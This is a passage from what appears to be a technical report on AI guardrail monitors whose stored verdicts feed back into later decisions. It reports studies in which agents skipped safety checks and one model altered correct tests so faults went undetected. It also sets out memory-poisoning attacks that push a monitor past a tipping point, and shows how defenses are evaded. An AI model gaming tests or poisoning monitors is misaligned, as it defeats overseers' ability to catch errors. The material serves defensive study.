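As the share of wrong records grows from 50% to 87%, agreement rises from 84% to 90% and accuracy falls from 50% to 13%. This memory has two stable states, with 13% and 87% wrong records. Agreement is the same in both, so someone who saw only the agreement rate could not tell a mostly sound memory from a captured one.

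Checking new answers for consistency before storing them can make a memory less accurate. When Chen and colleagues added such a check, the memories ended up 99.3% wrong with every model they tested, almost the theoretical maximum. The check favored whichever answer was already in the majority, so it kept out correct answers that might have helped the memory recover.

### What a small random sample reveals

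A company can recover the missing outcomes by picking cases to examine at random instead of relying on the monitor to pick them. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe did this for fraud. Stripe let through a small random share of the payments its model would have blocked, then waited to see which ones cardholders disputed.

He illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, the model would block 100,000. Stripe lets 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraud. Each released payment represents 20 that the model would block, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and the other 20,000 are false alarms. Another 10,000 frauds occur among the payments the model allowed, so it catches about 89% of all fraud. Without the released payments, Stripe would know only about the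 10,000 frauds the model missed.

Stripe could also use the sample to train new models, giving each released payment 20 times the normal weight. To reduce the cost, it released more payments near the blocking threshold, where the model was least certain, and very few that looked most like fraud. But a payment with a one in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments, and Manapat says that single such payments made Stripe's measured performance jump up and down.

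A payments company can set a monthly budget for fraud that it lets through on purpose. Releasing blocked actions is much harder to justify when the monitor oversees AI agents, because a single released action might delete a database or publish customer records. Blocking more actions at random would not help, because a blocked action produces no outcome to learn from, and the extra blocks would interrupt legitimate work.

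The safer option is to leave the monitor's verdicts in force and have someone judge a random share of all cases, both allowed and blocked, without seeing the stored verdicts. In the example at the start of this section, a 10% sample would contain 94 allowed actions and six blocked ones. On average, it would include two missed violations and three false alarms, and multiplying these by ten gives the true totals of 20 and 30. Because the reviewer makes an independent judgment rather than observing the outcome, the result is only as good as the reviewer's information. A reviewer who can't look up whether the designer has signed an agreement may repeat the monitor's mistake. Counts this small are also imprecise, and even a larger sample can miss a small cluster of errors.

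Review takes time, but checking less does not always save work. Deng simulated a fraud system that could approve or block payments automatically only when random checks showed that doing so was safe enough. Everything else went to human analysts. On one set of online payments, with labels arriving three days late, the total share of payments that people had to review depended on the rate of random checks:

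| Random checks | Total human review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Too few random checks left the system without the evidence to automate more decisions, while too many took up the analysts' time. The best rate differed between datasets, and random checks were less useful when labels arrived late. On a second set of card payments, with 10% random checks, a seven-hour label delay reduced how often the evidence justified automatic decisions from 25.4% to 2.9%.

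## What changes when verdicts are condensed into rules or summaries

The monitors described so far mostly store individual cases. Many others store general rules or summaries that a language model writes after reading past cases, such as AGrail's stored checks and LiSA's policy statements. A rule takes up less of the prompt than the cases behind it and can apply to requests that resemble none of them. But a wrong rule affects more requests than a wrong case, and it can reappear after someone deletes it.

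### From one wrong verdict to a rule and back

Suppose the monitor in the contractor example also writes rules each night from its stored records. A mistake could then develop like this:

1. On Monday the monitor wrongly allows an agent to email customers' addresses to the freelance designer.
2. That night the model reads the record and writes a rule: "Contractors working for the company may receive customer files." The rule doesn't mention data-protection agreements because the record didn't.
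3. During the week, agents ask to send customer files to a translator, an accountant and a call center. A similarity search might not return Monday's record for all of these requests, but the rule covers every one, and the monitor allows them.
4. The system stores the new verdicts as records.
5. An employee notices the rule and deletes it.
6. That night the model reads the week's records, sees that contractors regularly receive customer files, and writes the same rule again.

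Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, use the word propagation for the direct reuse of a stored mistake, as when the rule leads the monitor to allow the translator's file. They call it reproduction when the mistake reappears in a newly written rule, as it does after the employee's deletion. The path runs as follows:

stored rule → new decisions → records of those decisions → new rule

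As with a wrong record, deleting the rule doesn't reverse the decisions made under it. Deleting only the original record doesn't remove its information from a summary that has already absorbed it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested agents' memories and found that deleted information remained about as recoverable from the summaries as if nothing had been deleted. One remedy, which *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) examines, is to track which records went into each summary and, after a deletion, rebuild the summary from the remaining records.

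Thoroughly deleting a false belief from an agent's memory can improve its performance. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent in a virtual world that had written in its memory file that it must throw blocks to build a tower, when it could place them. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built taller towers.

### Keeping the cases and discarding the rules

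Wang's group compared four kinds of memory for agents:

- Trajectory memory stores each attempt at a task in full, with its actions, observations and outcome.
- Abstraction memory supplies the agent with rules and summaries drawn from past attempts.
- Joint memory supplies both.
- Anti-Persistence, the group's own design, stores full attempts, writes fresh guidance for the current task and then throws the guidance away.

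For each task, Anti-Persistence shows past attempts unchanged, extracts useful actions from successes, drafts a plan from successes, or writes warnings from failures. It usually picks the option that has worked best on similar tasks, after a small penalty for any extra model call, and occasionally tries the others.

The agents did household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), shopped online (WebShop) and carried out elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and measured success on separate tasks. These are the success rates after the tenth round, averaged over three runs:

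| Model and benchmark | Trajectory | Abstraction | Joint | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
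| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Adding stored rules to the full attempts (joint memory) lowered success in seven of the nine settings. It raised success in the other two, Gemma on WebShop and on ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld, Gemma did better with joint memory than with Anti-Persistence, 56.3% to 54.1%, although Anti-Persistence's results there varied widely between runs. Reflexion, an older method in which the agent stores written reflections on its attempts, also slightly outperformed Anti-Persistence with Gemma on ALFWorld, at 98.0%. Anti-Persistence's lead over trajectory memory averaged about eight points with Llama and Qwen but three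 with Gemma, the model that did best without any memory, so the advantage may shrink as models improve.

The cleanest evidence against storing rules comes from running the same system with its rules kept or discarded. Keeping them lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen lost 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop. Stored rules therefore hurt these agents, but direct reuse of bad rules could explain the whole loss, even if those rules never led to new bad ones.

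To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged stored rules whose use was associated with success rates at least five points lower. In most of six settings, new rules written from attempts that had used a flagged rule were flagged more often than other new rules, by up to 55 percentage points. But a rule that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks would be flagged even if it were sound, and so would later rules about the same tasks. The researchers also lacked the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the differences are. They present the result only as an association, and although reproduction is a plausible mechanism, nobody has yet isolated it.

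Stored rules can help when they are correct. On 30 tasks from another benchmark, AppWorld, correct rules written in advance raised Qwen's success rate from 23% to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it to 20%. Checking rules before storing them gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule on WebShop, abstraction memory's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, but permanently adding the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

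All these tasks ended in an observed success or failure, but monitors often don't get to see how a case turned out. Anti-Persistence uses those outcomes to decide which attempts to imitate and which to avoid. A monitor could still discard its rules after each case, but without such outcomes it would have no basis for choosing which of its verdicts to learn from. Its stored labels are also conclusions, whereas an agent's stored attempt is mostly a record of what happened. If the monitor drafted a temporary rule for each new case from the same week of wrong "allow" verdicts, it would probably produce the same wrong rule every time. A closer equivalent to Anti-Persistence would keep the facts of each case and work out the label again.

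### Correct cases can produce wrong rules

A rule can be wrong even when every verdict behind it was right. If all the contractors in the records had signed agreements, the monitor was right to allow files to be sent to them. But a summary that omits the agreements would also lead the monitor to allow a file to be sent to a contractor who hasn't signed one.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that agents often drop such conditions. Users told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a minor coding chore, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction. The researchers then gave agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without a memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With their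 own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Raw transcripts of the same chores did less harm, but the two models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs. When the agent worked through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, Sonnet did equally badly with notes and transcripts, at about 83%. A model can therefore overgeneralize while reading a case, even if nobody has written a rule.

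The difference between notes and transcripts was much larger in another experiment. Agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests, then were given correct tests and broken code. In 82.3% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct tests so that they no longer caught the fault, compared with 0.8% of runs with transcripts and 3.2% with no memory.

Notes can also distort later judgments, and judging is closer to what a monitor does. After users complained that overly kind feedback had let errors through, Opus 4.7 wrote notes that led it to report flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A monitor that wrote itself a similar note after missing a violation could start raising false alarms on unrelated cases.

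Repeated rewriting makes the problem worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. They had the model condense the correct solutions into lessons and update those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it condensed all the solutions in one step, it still solved every puzzle.

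On a longer series of puzzles, the group changed what the model could do to its lessons at each update:

| How the memory changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| It only adds lessons and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| It adds and deletes lessons but rewrites none | 64.0% |
| It only adds lessons and cannot see the old ones | 70.0% |
| The memory keeps the worked solutions instead | 76.6% |

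Hiding the old lessons from the model raised accuracy by 20 points, presumably because it could no longer build on its earlier mistakes. A monitor could also write each new rule from the cases alone, without seeing its previous rules. It could still repeat its earlier mistakes, though, because the cases would reflect those previous rules.

The explanation behind a rule may be wrong too. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes agents that misjudged why they had failed and stored the unsupported explanation as a rule for later tasks.

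### How doubt disappears from a summary

Monday's stored reason might have read, "The designer seems to be working for the company, so this is probably fine." The nightly rule omits "seems" and "probably." *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied this loss of hedging with an agent that controls access to a company's files. An employee named Alice has the lowest clearance, "viewer," but the agent's memory wrongly describes her as an administrator.

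When the memory contained the plain statement "Alice's clearance is admin," all five models tested granted every request that clearance would cover, which was 81% of the total. When the memory described her as "probably" an admin, the two Claude models granted none, and the other three granted 24% to 40%. Four of the five models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement. Naming a source also made little difference, so citing a claim's source does not replace stating how certain the claim is.

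Kwon then tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. In one set of conversations, Alice really had become an administrator but later lost the role in a session the products never processed. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. It granted none when the same conversation also mentioned the revocation. These figures come from only 16 requests per product and condition, and Kwon designed the scenarios to expose the problem, so the figures don't indicate how common it is.

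When the model that extracts the facts was told to preserve expressions of doubt, wrong grants on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. Adding an "unverified" tag to a confidently worded record helped less, lowering wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. This weakens the case for merely marking a monitor's records as unchecked. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory made the agents refer every request to a person, even when the memory was right. When three of the models could check an official directory, they decided every request correctly.

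### How evidence disappears from a summary

A wrong conclusion is hard to correct once the facts behind it are gone. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), Kwon gave models a shopping list, such as seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, along with a false note that the pens came to $27. The models accepted a total of $55 instead of $46. A short memory then carried over to a new session, where Kwon told the models that the pens subtotal was wrong and asked them to recheck.

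When the memory kept only the wrong total, neither the small Llama 3.1 8B nor the much larger Grok 4.3 ever recovered the right answer. When it kept the list of items instead, they recovered it 99% to 100% of the time. Padding the wrong total with filler text didn't help, so length didn't explain the difference.

The wrong total was also worse than no memory. With an empty memory, Llama and Grok always declined to answer. With the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. GPT-5.4 and the newer Claude models declined in both conditions, but when Kwon required a number, they returned the old wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases.

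A monitor that must return "allow" or "block" faces a similar constraint. In a customer-service test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always passed such cases to a person when they had that option. Without it, GPT-5.4 carried out a wrong exchange 79% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 4% of the time. A third answer, such as "refer to a person," would let a monitor avoid repeating a conclusion it can't check.

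The damage grows when each memory is built from the previous one. In a chain of eight running totals, one error at the start made about seven of the eight totals wrong, and a correction at the end never worked. Keeping the items in memory did protect shorter chains, but by the eighth step the list no longer fit in the fixed-size memory, and correction failed there too.

Ordinary summaries tend to omit details that seem minor but affect the answer. Kwon had a small model summarize conversations in which an easily overlooked rule or exemption determined an amount of money. As the summaries got shorter, the share of errors that a second model could correct fell from 46% to zero. When Kwon told the summarizing model to keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer, the share stayed between 56% and 82%.

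### Whether to store rules or cases

Suppose 20 kinds of contractor request customer files, the same correct rule applies to all of them, and the monitor errs on 5% of first verdicts. For simplicity, assume that a stored case settles all later cases of its kind, and that a rule settles all 20 kinds:

| What the monitor reuses | Chance that no kind goes wrong | Chance that all 20 go wrong | Average number wrong |
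|---|---|---|---|
| The first case of each kind | 36% | Almost zero | 1 |
| A rule drawn from one verdict | 95% | 5% | 1 |
| A rule drawn from the majority of three independent verdicts | 99.3% | 0.7% | About 0.15 |

A rule based on a single verdict is wrong no more often on average than stored cases are, but when it is wrong, it is wrong in every case it is applied to. A rule based on several independent verdicts works better than storing cases, but it is hard to keep the verdicts independent, because once a rule exists, later verdicts follow it. The calculation also assumes that one rule fits every kind of contractor. If accountants need different treatment, even a rule based on correct verdicts will fail for them.

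Rules are also easier for an employee to check against company policy, since the employee can read one sentence instead of dozens of records. A growing collection of full cases eventually becomes too long to use, so Zhang and colleagues expect agents to need some condensing. When they let four models manage their own memories, all four improved at first, but the accumulated lessons later started to hurt performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% without a memory to 40%, then fell to 18%.

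Little of this evidence comes from monitors. In LiSA, Kim and colleagues compared cases with rules when some of the feedback was wrong, but that feedback didn't come from the guardrail's own verdicts. Until someone tests the formats in a monitor that reuses its own verdicts, keeping the cases as the main record is safer. The system can then write rules from verdicts that the monitor reached without seeing any earlier rule.

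### What a record should keep

To let someone decide a case again, a record needs more than a label and a one-line reason:

- **The facts that matter under the policy, in their original wording.** For Monday's email, these are the recipient's name, the contents of the file and the status of the agreement. If nobody checked the agreement, the record should state that.
- **The monitor's reason, including its doubts.** The doubt belongs in the sentence itself, since models partly ignore a separate tag.
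- **The label, stored apart from the facts.** The monitor can then judge the case again without seeing its earlier answer.
- **The policy in force at the time.** A verdict may have been right under an older version.
- **The label's provenance.** This includes who or what assigned it and which records and rules were in the prompt.
- **A note of anything left out.** When Kwon's shopping list was too long for the memory, Claude Opus 4.8 added up the remaining items without any warning in all 96 tests. After Kwon added a line stating how many items were missing, it pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of them. Llama 3.1 8B mostly ignored the line.

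With such a record, an employee could look up the designer weeks later, find no signed agreement and change the label. The employee couldn't do this with only the sentence "Contractors working for the company may receive customer files", because it doesn't name the designer.

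## How planted records exploit the same loop

An attacker can also deliberately put a wrong record into a monitor's memory, which researchers call memory poisoning. The monitor treats the planted record like any other, so it may repeat the label in a new decision and store that decision too. The monitor's own mistakes occur where the model is weak, but an attacker can choose their subject. Someone who wants customer files only needs to plant wrong "allow" records about those files and can leave the rest of the memory correct.

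A few planted records can therefore do a lot of damage. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 false statements to an assistant's memory of past conversations, about 1.2% of its contents. The assistant's accuracy on 120 test questions fell from 85% to 30%. A false statement came first in the search results for every question, and false statements made up 20% of the retrieved records.

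### What happens after the attacker leaves

In the worked example, an attacker can plant enough wrong records to push a group of similar cases past the 50% tipping point. After that, the monitor's own verdicts tend to sustain the error without further planting. A group of 100 records with 13 wrong ones would need 75 more wrong records to pass that point. A group of ten with one wrong record would need nine more, though fewer could be enough by chance.

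*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that follows a planted item through an agent's later work. The benchmark plants one item at a single point in each of 155 sequences of tasks, such as banking and travel planning. It then distinguishes sessions in which the agent retrieves the original item from those in which the agent retrieves a version it wrote or rewrote later. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

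The benchmark leaves retrieved records out of what the agent stores after each session, so they aren't automatically saved again. A new copy of the planted material is stored only if it also appears in the agent's own work, for example because the agent acted on it. A monitor that stores only the case and its verdict has the same protection, but if it copies a label from a retrieved record, that label is still stored as the new verdict.

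### Detectors that retrained on traffic they had accepted

Security researchers demonstrated a similar loop long before language models had memories. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learns what normal traffic on a large computer network looks like and flags unusual surges. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) explains that, in the experiments, the detector retrained each week on the past week's traffic, excluding everything it had flagged. Any suspicious traffic it had missed was therefore included in the data it used to learn what was normal.

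An attacker could exploit this by adding traffic before a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network to make it unusable. One week of extra traffic that raised the average volume on the affected links by 10% increased the share of attacks the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. In a gradual version, the attacker added a little more each week, so each retrained detector accepted the next increase. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an early report on the work, reports that the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks of 5% increases.

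The 2009 paper's defense was a detector less sensitive to extreme values. Keeping all past data can also help. Huang and colleagues report that, for another simple detector, the number of data points an attacker must control grows exponentially with how far they want to shift it. But keeping all past data also makes the detector adapt more slowly to real changes. A large memory provides less of this protection, since only the records close to a given case affect the monitor's decision.

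Later attacks targeted the text that language models retrieve. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that planting five texts per question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *AgentPoison* (2024) tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health records agent. Its attacks poisoned under 0.1% of the records and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. They changed normal performance by less than 1%, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed them.

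### Comparing what several records suggest

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop starting from a planted record, with the agent storing the corrupted outcome as a precedent. The paper's summary for the ICML 2026 conference adds that, as a result, "future attacks become progressively easier." In agents without a defense, the success rate of planting records rose steadily over repeated interactions. The attack may have continued during those interactions, so the rise doesn't show how much the corrupted outcomes stored by the agent contributed.

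A-MemGuard's defense starts from the observation that a planted record often looks harmless when someone reads it alone. It therefore compares the reasoning that different records lead to:

1. The agent retrieves several records, four in most tests, and works out separately what each one implies for the current task.
2. It discards any record whose line of reasoning differs too much from the others.
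3. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" in a separate memory.
4. Before acting, it compares its plan with the stored lessons and reconsiders if the plan resembles one of them.

Wei's group tested the defense with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the different combinations of models and search methods:

| Test | Attack success without a defense | With A-MemGuard |
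|---|---|---|
| Health-record agent, at the retrieval stage | 100% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Health-record agent, on the whole task | 100% | 6.4% to 36.2% |
| Question-answering agent, on the whole task | 28.2% to 53.8% | 18.0% to 42.9% |
| General agent, records planted indirectly through its normal use | 66.3% to 66.7% | 23.3% to 25.6% |

The paper's headline reduction of over 95% applies only to the earlier stages of an attack. The improvement was smaller on whole tasks, and more than a third of the attacks still succeeded in two of the four health-record setups. The defense also lowered accuracy on ordinary health-record tasks from 83.0% to 71.3% with GPT-4o-mini and one search method, although accuracy rose slightly in one of the Llama setups.

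In that Llama setup, removing the lessons raised attack success only from 36.2% to 40.6%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 63.8% to 38.3%. Removing both the comparison and the lessons raised attack success to 71.3%, so the comparison seems to provide most of the protection. Retrieving more records strengthened that protection, with attack success falling from 42.1% with two records to 4.3% with eight, as one would expect if the wrong records are a small minority. In a captured group, retrieving more records would weaken it.

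### When agreement is weak evidence

Later work, from July 2026, found that consensus checks of this kind can fail. One reason to expect this is that agreement means much less when the records share an origin. Suppose allowed and blocked cases are equally common, and each record is right 80% of the time. If three independent records all support "allow," the odds that this is correct are

0.8³ : 0.2³ = 64 to 1

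If two of the records are copies of the third, they add no information, and the odds are

0.8 : 0.2 = 4 to 1

The three records look the same in both cases. A consensus check would have to track which earlier records influenced each one and count a record and its copies as a single vote.

Wei's group attributes the success of its comparison to how much harmful reasoning differs from harmless reasoning. In another collection of agent records, they found that the reasoning from harmful and harmless records shared on average less than 1% of its structure. A monitor's own mistakes probably don't stand out this way, because the same model wrote the reasons for its right and wrong verdicts. Monday's reason, that the recipient is a contractor working for the company, would resemble the reasons for many correct verdicts. Once the monitor has copied it a few times, a correct "block" could be the outlier,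 and A-MemGuard might store the correct reasoning as a lesson in what to avoid. Majority checks did similar harm in experiments by Chen's group that involved no attacker.

### Giving unchecked records less weight

Membrane is the guardrail that pairs conditions for blocking a request with conditions for permitting a similar but harmless one. It provides a more direct test because it outputs an allow-or-block verdict. Choi and colleagues started with a clean memory and planted wrong records at rates of 10% and 20%. Some were meant to make the guardrail refuse harmless requests, and others to make it allow attacks. They simulated one attacker who could influence only the feedback Membrane learns from, and a stronger one who could write directly to the memory.

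| Attacker | Poison rate | Harmless requests refused, when planted records aimed at refusals | Attacks missed, when planted records aimed at letting them through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Influences feedback | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Influences feedback | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Writes to the memory | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| Writes to the memory | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Writes to the memory, unvetted records at weight 0.1 | 10% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
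| Writes to the memory, unvetted records at weight 0.1 | 20% | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The number of missed attacks hardly changed. At full weight, planted records made up less than a tenth of what the search returned, and a separate relevance check discarded 33% to 44% of those. The rest reached the guardrail as background information, not as instructions. The guardrail model can also judge harm without these records, which should help with the plainly harmful requests in this benchmark. That ability would help less with a company's own rules, such as which contractors may receive customer files.

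False refusals were the greater weakness, tripling in the strongest case. They can also help an attacker. Huang and colleagues point out that users may turn off a spam filter that blocks too much legitimate mail. Choi's group usually froze the memory while testing, so the results don't show whether the wrong refusals would have led to more wrong records.

Reducing the weight of unvetted records to 0.1 restored nearly normal behavior in both tests. Membrane ranks records by similarity times weight. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and unrelated texts score about 0.5. At a weight of 0.1, even a perfect match scores only 0.1, so the search returned no planted records. The weight therefore excludes unvetted records almost completely. This does no harm when every unvetted record is an attack, but a monitor that stores its own unchecked verdicts would also stop retrieving those and could no longer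 learn from them.

Karunanidhi measured that cost. In his system, a record's ranking depends on a sum:

score = similarity weight × similarity + trust weight × trust

Trust was 0.7 for the assistant's own conversations and 0 for material from untrusted sources (a few smaller terms don't matter here). A false statement from an untrusted source therefore outranks a true one if its lead in similarity is greater than

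0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

With the system's default weights, this margin was 0.175, but the false statements led by about 0.32, so the defense had no detectable effect. Stronger weighting raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy under attack from 30.0% to 47.5%. But when the true answers came from an untrusted source, the same weighting hid all of them even without an attack. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, mostly because the assistant declined to answer.

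He suggests limiting how many retrieved records may come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this. For the monitor in the worked example, allowing at most one unchecked record among three would keep the error rate near 6%, if the other two are always right. Even an attacker who controlled every unchecked record could raise it only to 20%, the monitor's error rate with one wrong record in the prompt. The limit requires at least two checked records on each subject.

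All these weights depend on correct labels for where a record came from. *Forget to Improve* (2026) describes agents that run on small devices and consider a record's origin when deciding whether to keep it. Attacks with two to fifteen planted records succeeded about 80% of the time when the agents lacked this information and never when they had it. When the attacker could forge a record's origin, some attacks succeeded again.

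### Wrong records without an intruder

Many defenses look for signs of outside interference, which an honest mistake doesn't leave. Karunanidhi's system screened every new record before storing it. In a separate test, the screening caught 83% of instructions hidden in other text but none of the 360 false statements. A false statement can look exactly like a true one, so the screening would have needed the right answer from another source.

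*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks how records arrived instead of what they contain, flagging groups that share a writer or arrived in a sudden burst. Across 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets, it raised the median share of poisoning that the defense caught from 30% to 100%. But a self-storing monitor writes all its own records, right and wrong, as cases come in. Monday's "allow" has the same writer as every correct record and arrived at an ordinary time, so neither signal distinguishes it from them.

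An accurate note of origin has the same limitation. It can show whether a record came from an outsider or the monitor, but not whether the monitor's verdict was correct. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, every wrong record added after the start was the model's own honest mistake, so a detector for planted content would have found nothing new to flag, even in memories that ended up 99% wrong.

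A check on a record's effects doesn't depend on who wrote the record. Huang and colleagues describe a defense for spam filters that trains the filter with and without each new message and compares the two versions on a set of emails with known labels. It permanently rejects any message that makes the filter substantially worse. This stopped every attack message of one common type. With no attack under way, the defense lowered the share of legitimate mail the filter recognized from 98% to 95% and raised the share of spam it recognized from 80% to 87%.

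A company could test each new record in a similar way, by adding it to the memory and running the monitor on cases with known verdicts. This would catch a bad record only if the test cases included a close match for it. Monday's record, for example, would pass unless one of the cases involved sending a customer file to a contractor without an agreement.

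## Choosing which verdicts enter and stay in the memory

An admission rule is a check that a record must pass before the system stores it, such as a test on cases with known verdicts. A deletion rule removes records later. Both have to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, and a rule that does this poorly can leave the memory worse than it would be with no rule.

### Four admission rules in three agents

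Xiong and colleagues compared admission rules in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and another planned a car's path over the next three seconds. The third looked for attacks on internet-connected devices. It read measurements of network traffic, such as packet rates and protocol types, and chose one of 34 labels, including "benign traffic." This agent is the most like a monitor of the three because it judges activity it did not produce.

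Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and retrieved one to four of them for each task. The group then compared four rules for storing the agent's new answers: store none (a fixed memory), store all, store only those a language model judged to be good, or store only those that matched the known correct answer. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer.

| Admission rule | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Intrusion detector, accuracy | Detector's records at the end |
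|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.25% | 100 |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.00% | 1,300 |
| Model as filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.67% | 1,083 |
| Simulated human filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.33% | 860 |

The driving agent lost eight points when it stored everything, and the health-records agent lost almost four, nearly a quarter of its accuracy. The detector lost only three correct answers out of 1,200 cases, but it also gained little from the filters. Even the simulated human added only 37 correct answers compared with the fixed memory. Chance could easily move each of the detector's figures by a point or more.

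The detector's memory sizes show that its model filter was weak. Of the detector's 1,200 new answers, 728 were right and 472 were wrong. The filter let 983 into the memory, so at least 255 of the stored answers were wrong, and the filter stopped fewer than half of the mistakes.

The health-records agent did much better with a filter that was hardly stricter. The filter accepted an answer whenever the agent signaled that it had finished the task, and by the same arithmetic more than half of the accepted answers were wrong. Even so, accuracy nearly doubled compared with the fixed memory. A program that returns the wrong answer can still show how to query the database. For the driving agent, the model filter was worse than storing nothing.

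Errors spread because agents imitate close matches in their memory, a tendency Xiong's group calls experience-following. The driving agent also showed this tendency with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. When the agent stored everything or used the model filter, the gap between it and the version with corrected records widened over time. With the simulated human filter, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better than the corrected version.

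It is unclear why the detector was affected so little, but one likely reason is that its mistakes could fall on any of 33 wrong labels, so the three records it retrieved would seldom have the same wrong label. Bodner's tests showed that wrong labels do less harm when they differ from one another. A monitor that only allows or blocks lacks this protection, so the detector's result may understate the risk. Storing everything did not beat a small fixed memory in any of the three agents, so a fixed set of checked records is a sensible starting point.

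### Deleting records by disuse or track record

Xiong's group then added deletion rules. One removes records that the agent has hardly retrieved during the last 200 or 300 tasks. Another applies once the agent has retrieved a record about five times. It uses the same filter that admitted the records to rate how well those tasks went, and deletes the record if the average rating is too low.

| Filter | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detector | Detector's records at the end |
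|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% | 1,083 |
| Model | Disuse | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 163 |
| Model | Track record | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 1,115 |
| Model | Both | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% | 160 |
| Simulated human | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% | 860 |
| Simulated human | Disuse | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% | 148 |
| Simulated human | Track record | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% | 755 |
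| Simulated human | Both | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% | 82 |

Here the detector's accuracy depended heavily on the judge. Deleting by track record raised it to 67.7% when the simulated human judged, but cut it to 53.1%, seven points below storing everything, when the model judged. Xiong and colleagues explain that a model with little knowledge of the task can misjudge answers and so delete useful records. A judge that prefers a certain kind of wrong answer will also keep the records that lead to it and remove those that lead away from it. With a deletion rule, an unreliable judge can therefore damage the memory by removing records as well as by adding them.

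Five uses are also a small sample. If a record accompanies a right answer 60% of the time, about the detector's average, there is a 32% chance that at most two of its first five uses will accompany right answers, and the detector's rule will then delete it. An older, more cautious algorithm called IB3 keeps only records that have classified other cases correctly to a statistically significant degree, according to *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020). Both rules require knowing which answers were right.

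With the simulated human filter and both deletion rules, the detector did as well with 82 records as it had with 860. A memory this small also suits a monitor because a person could read all 82 records.

### When a memory of unchecked labels helped

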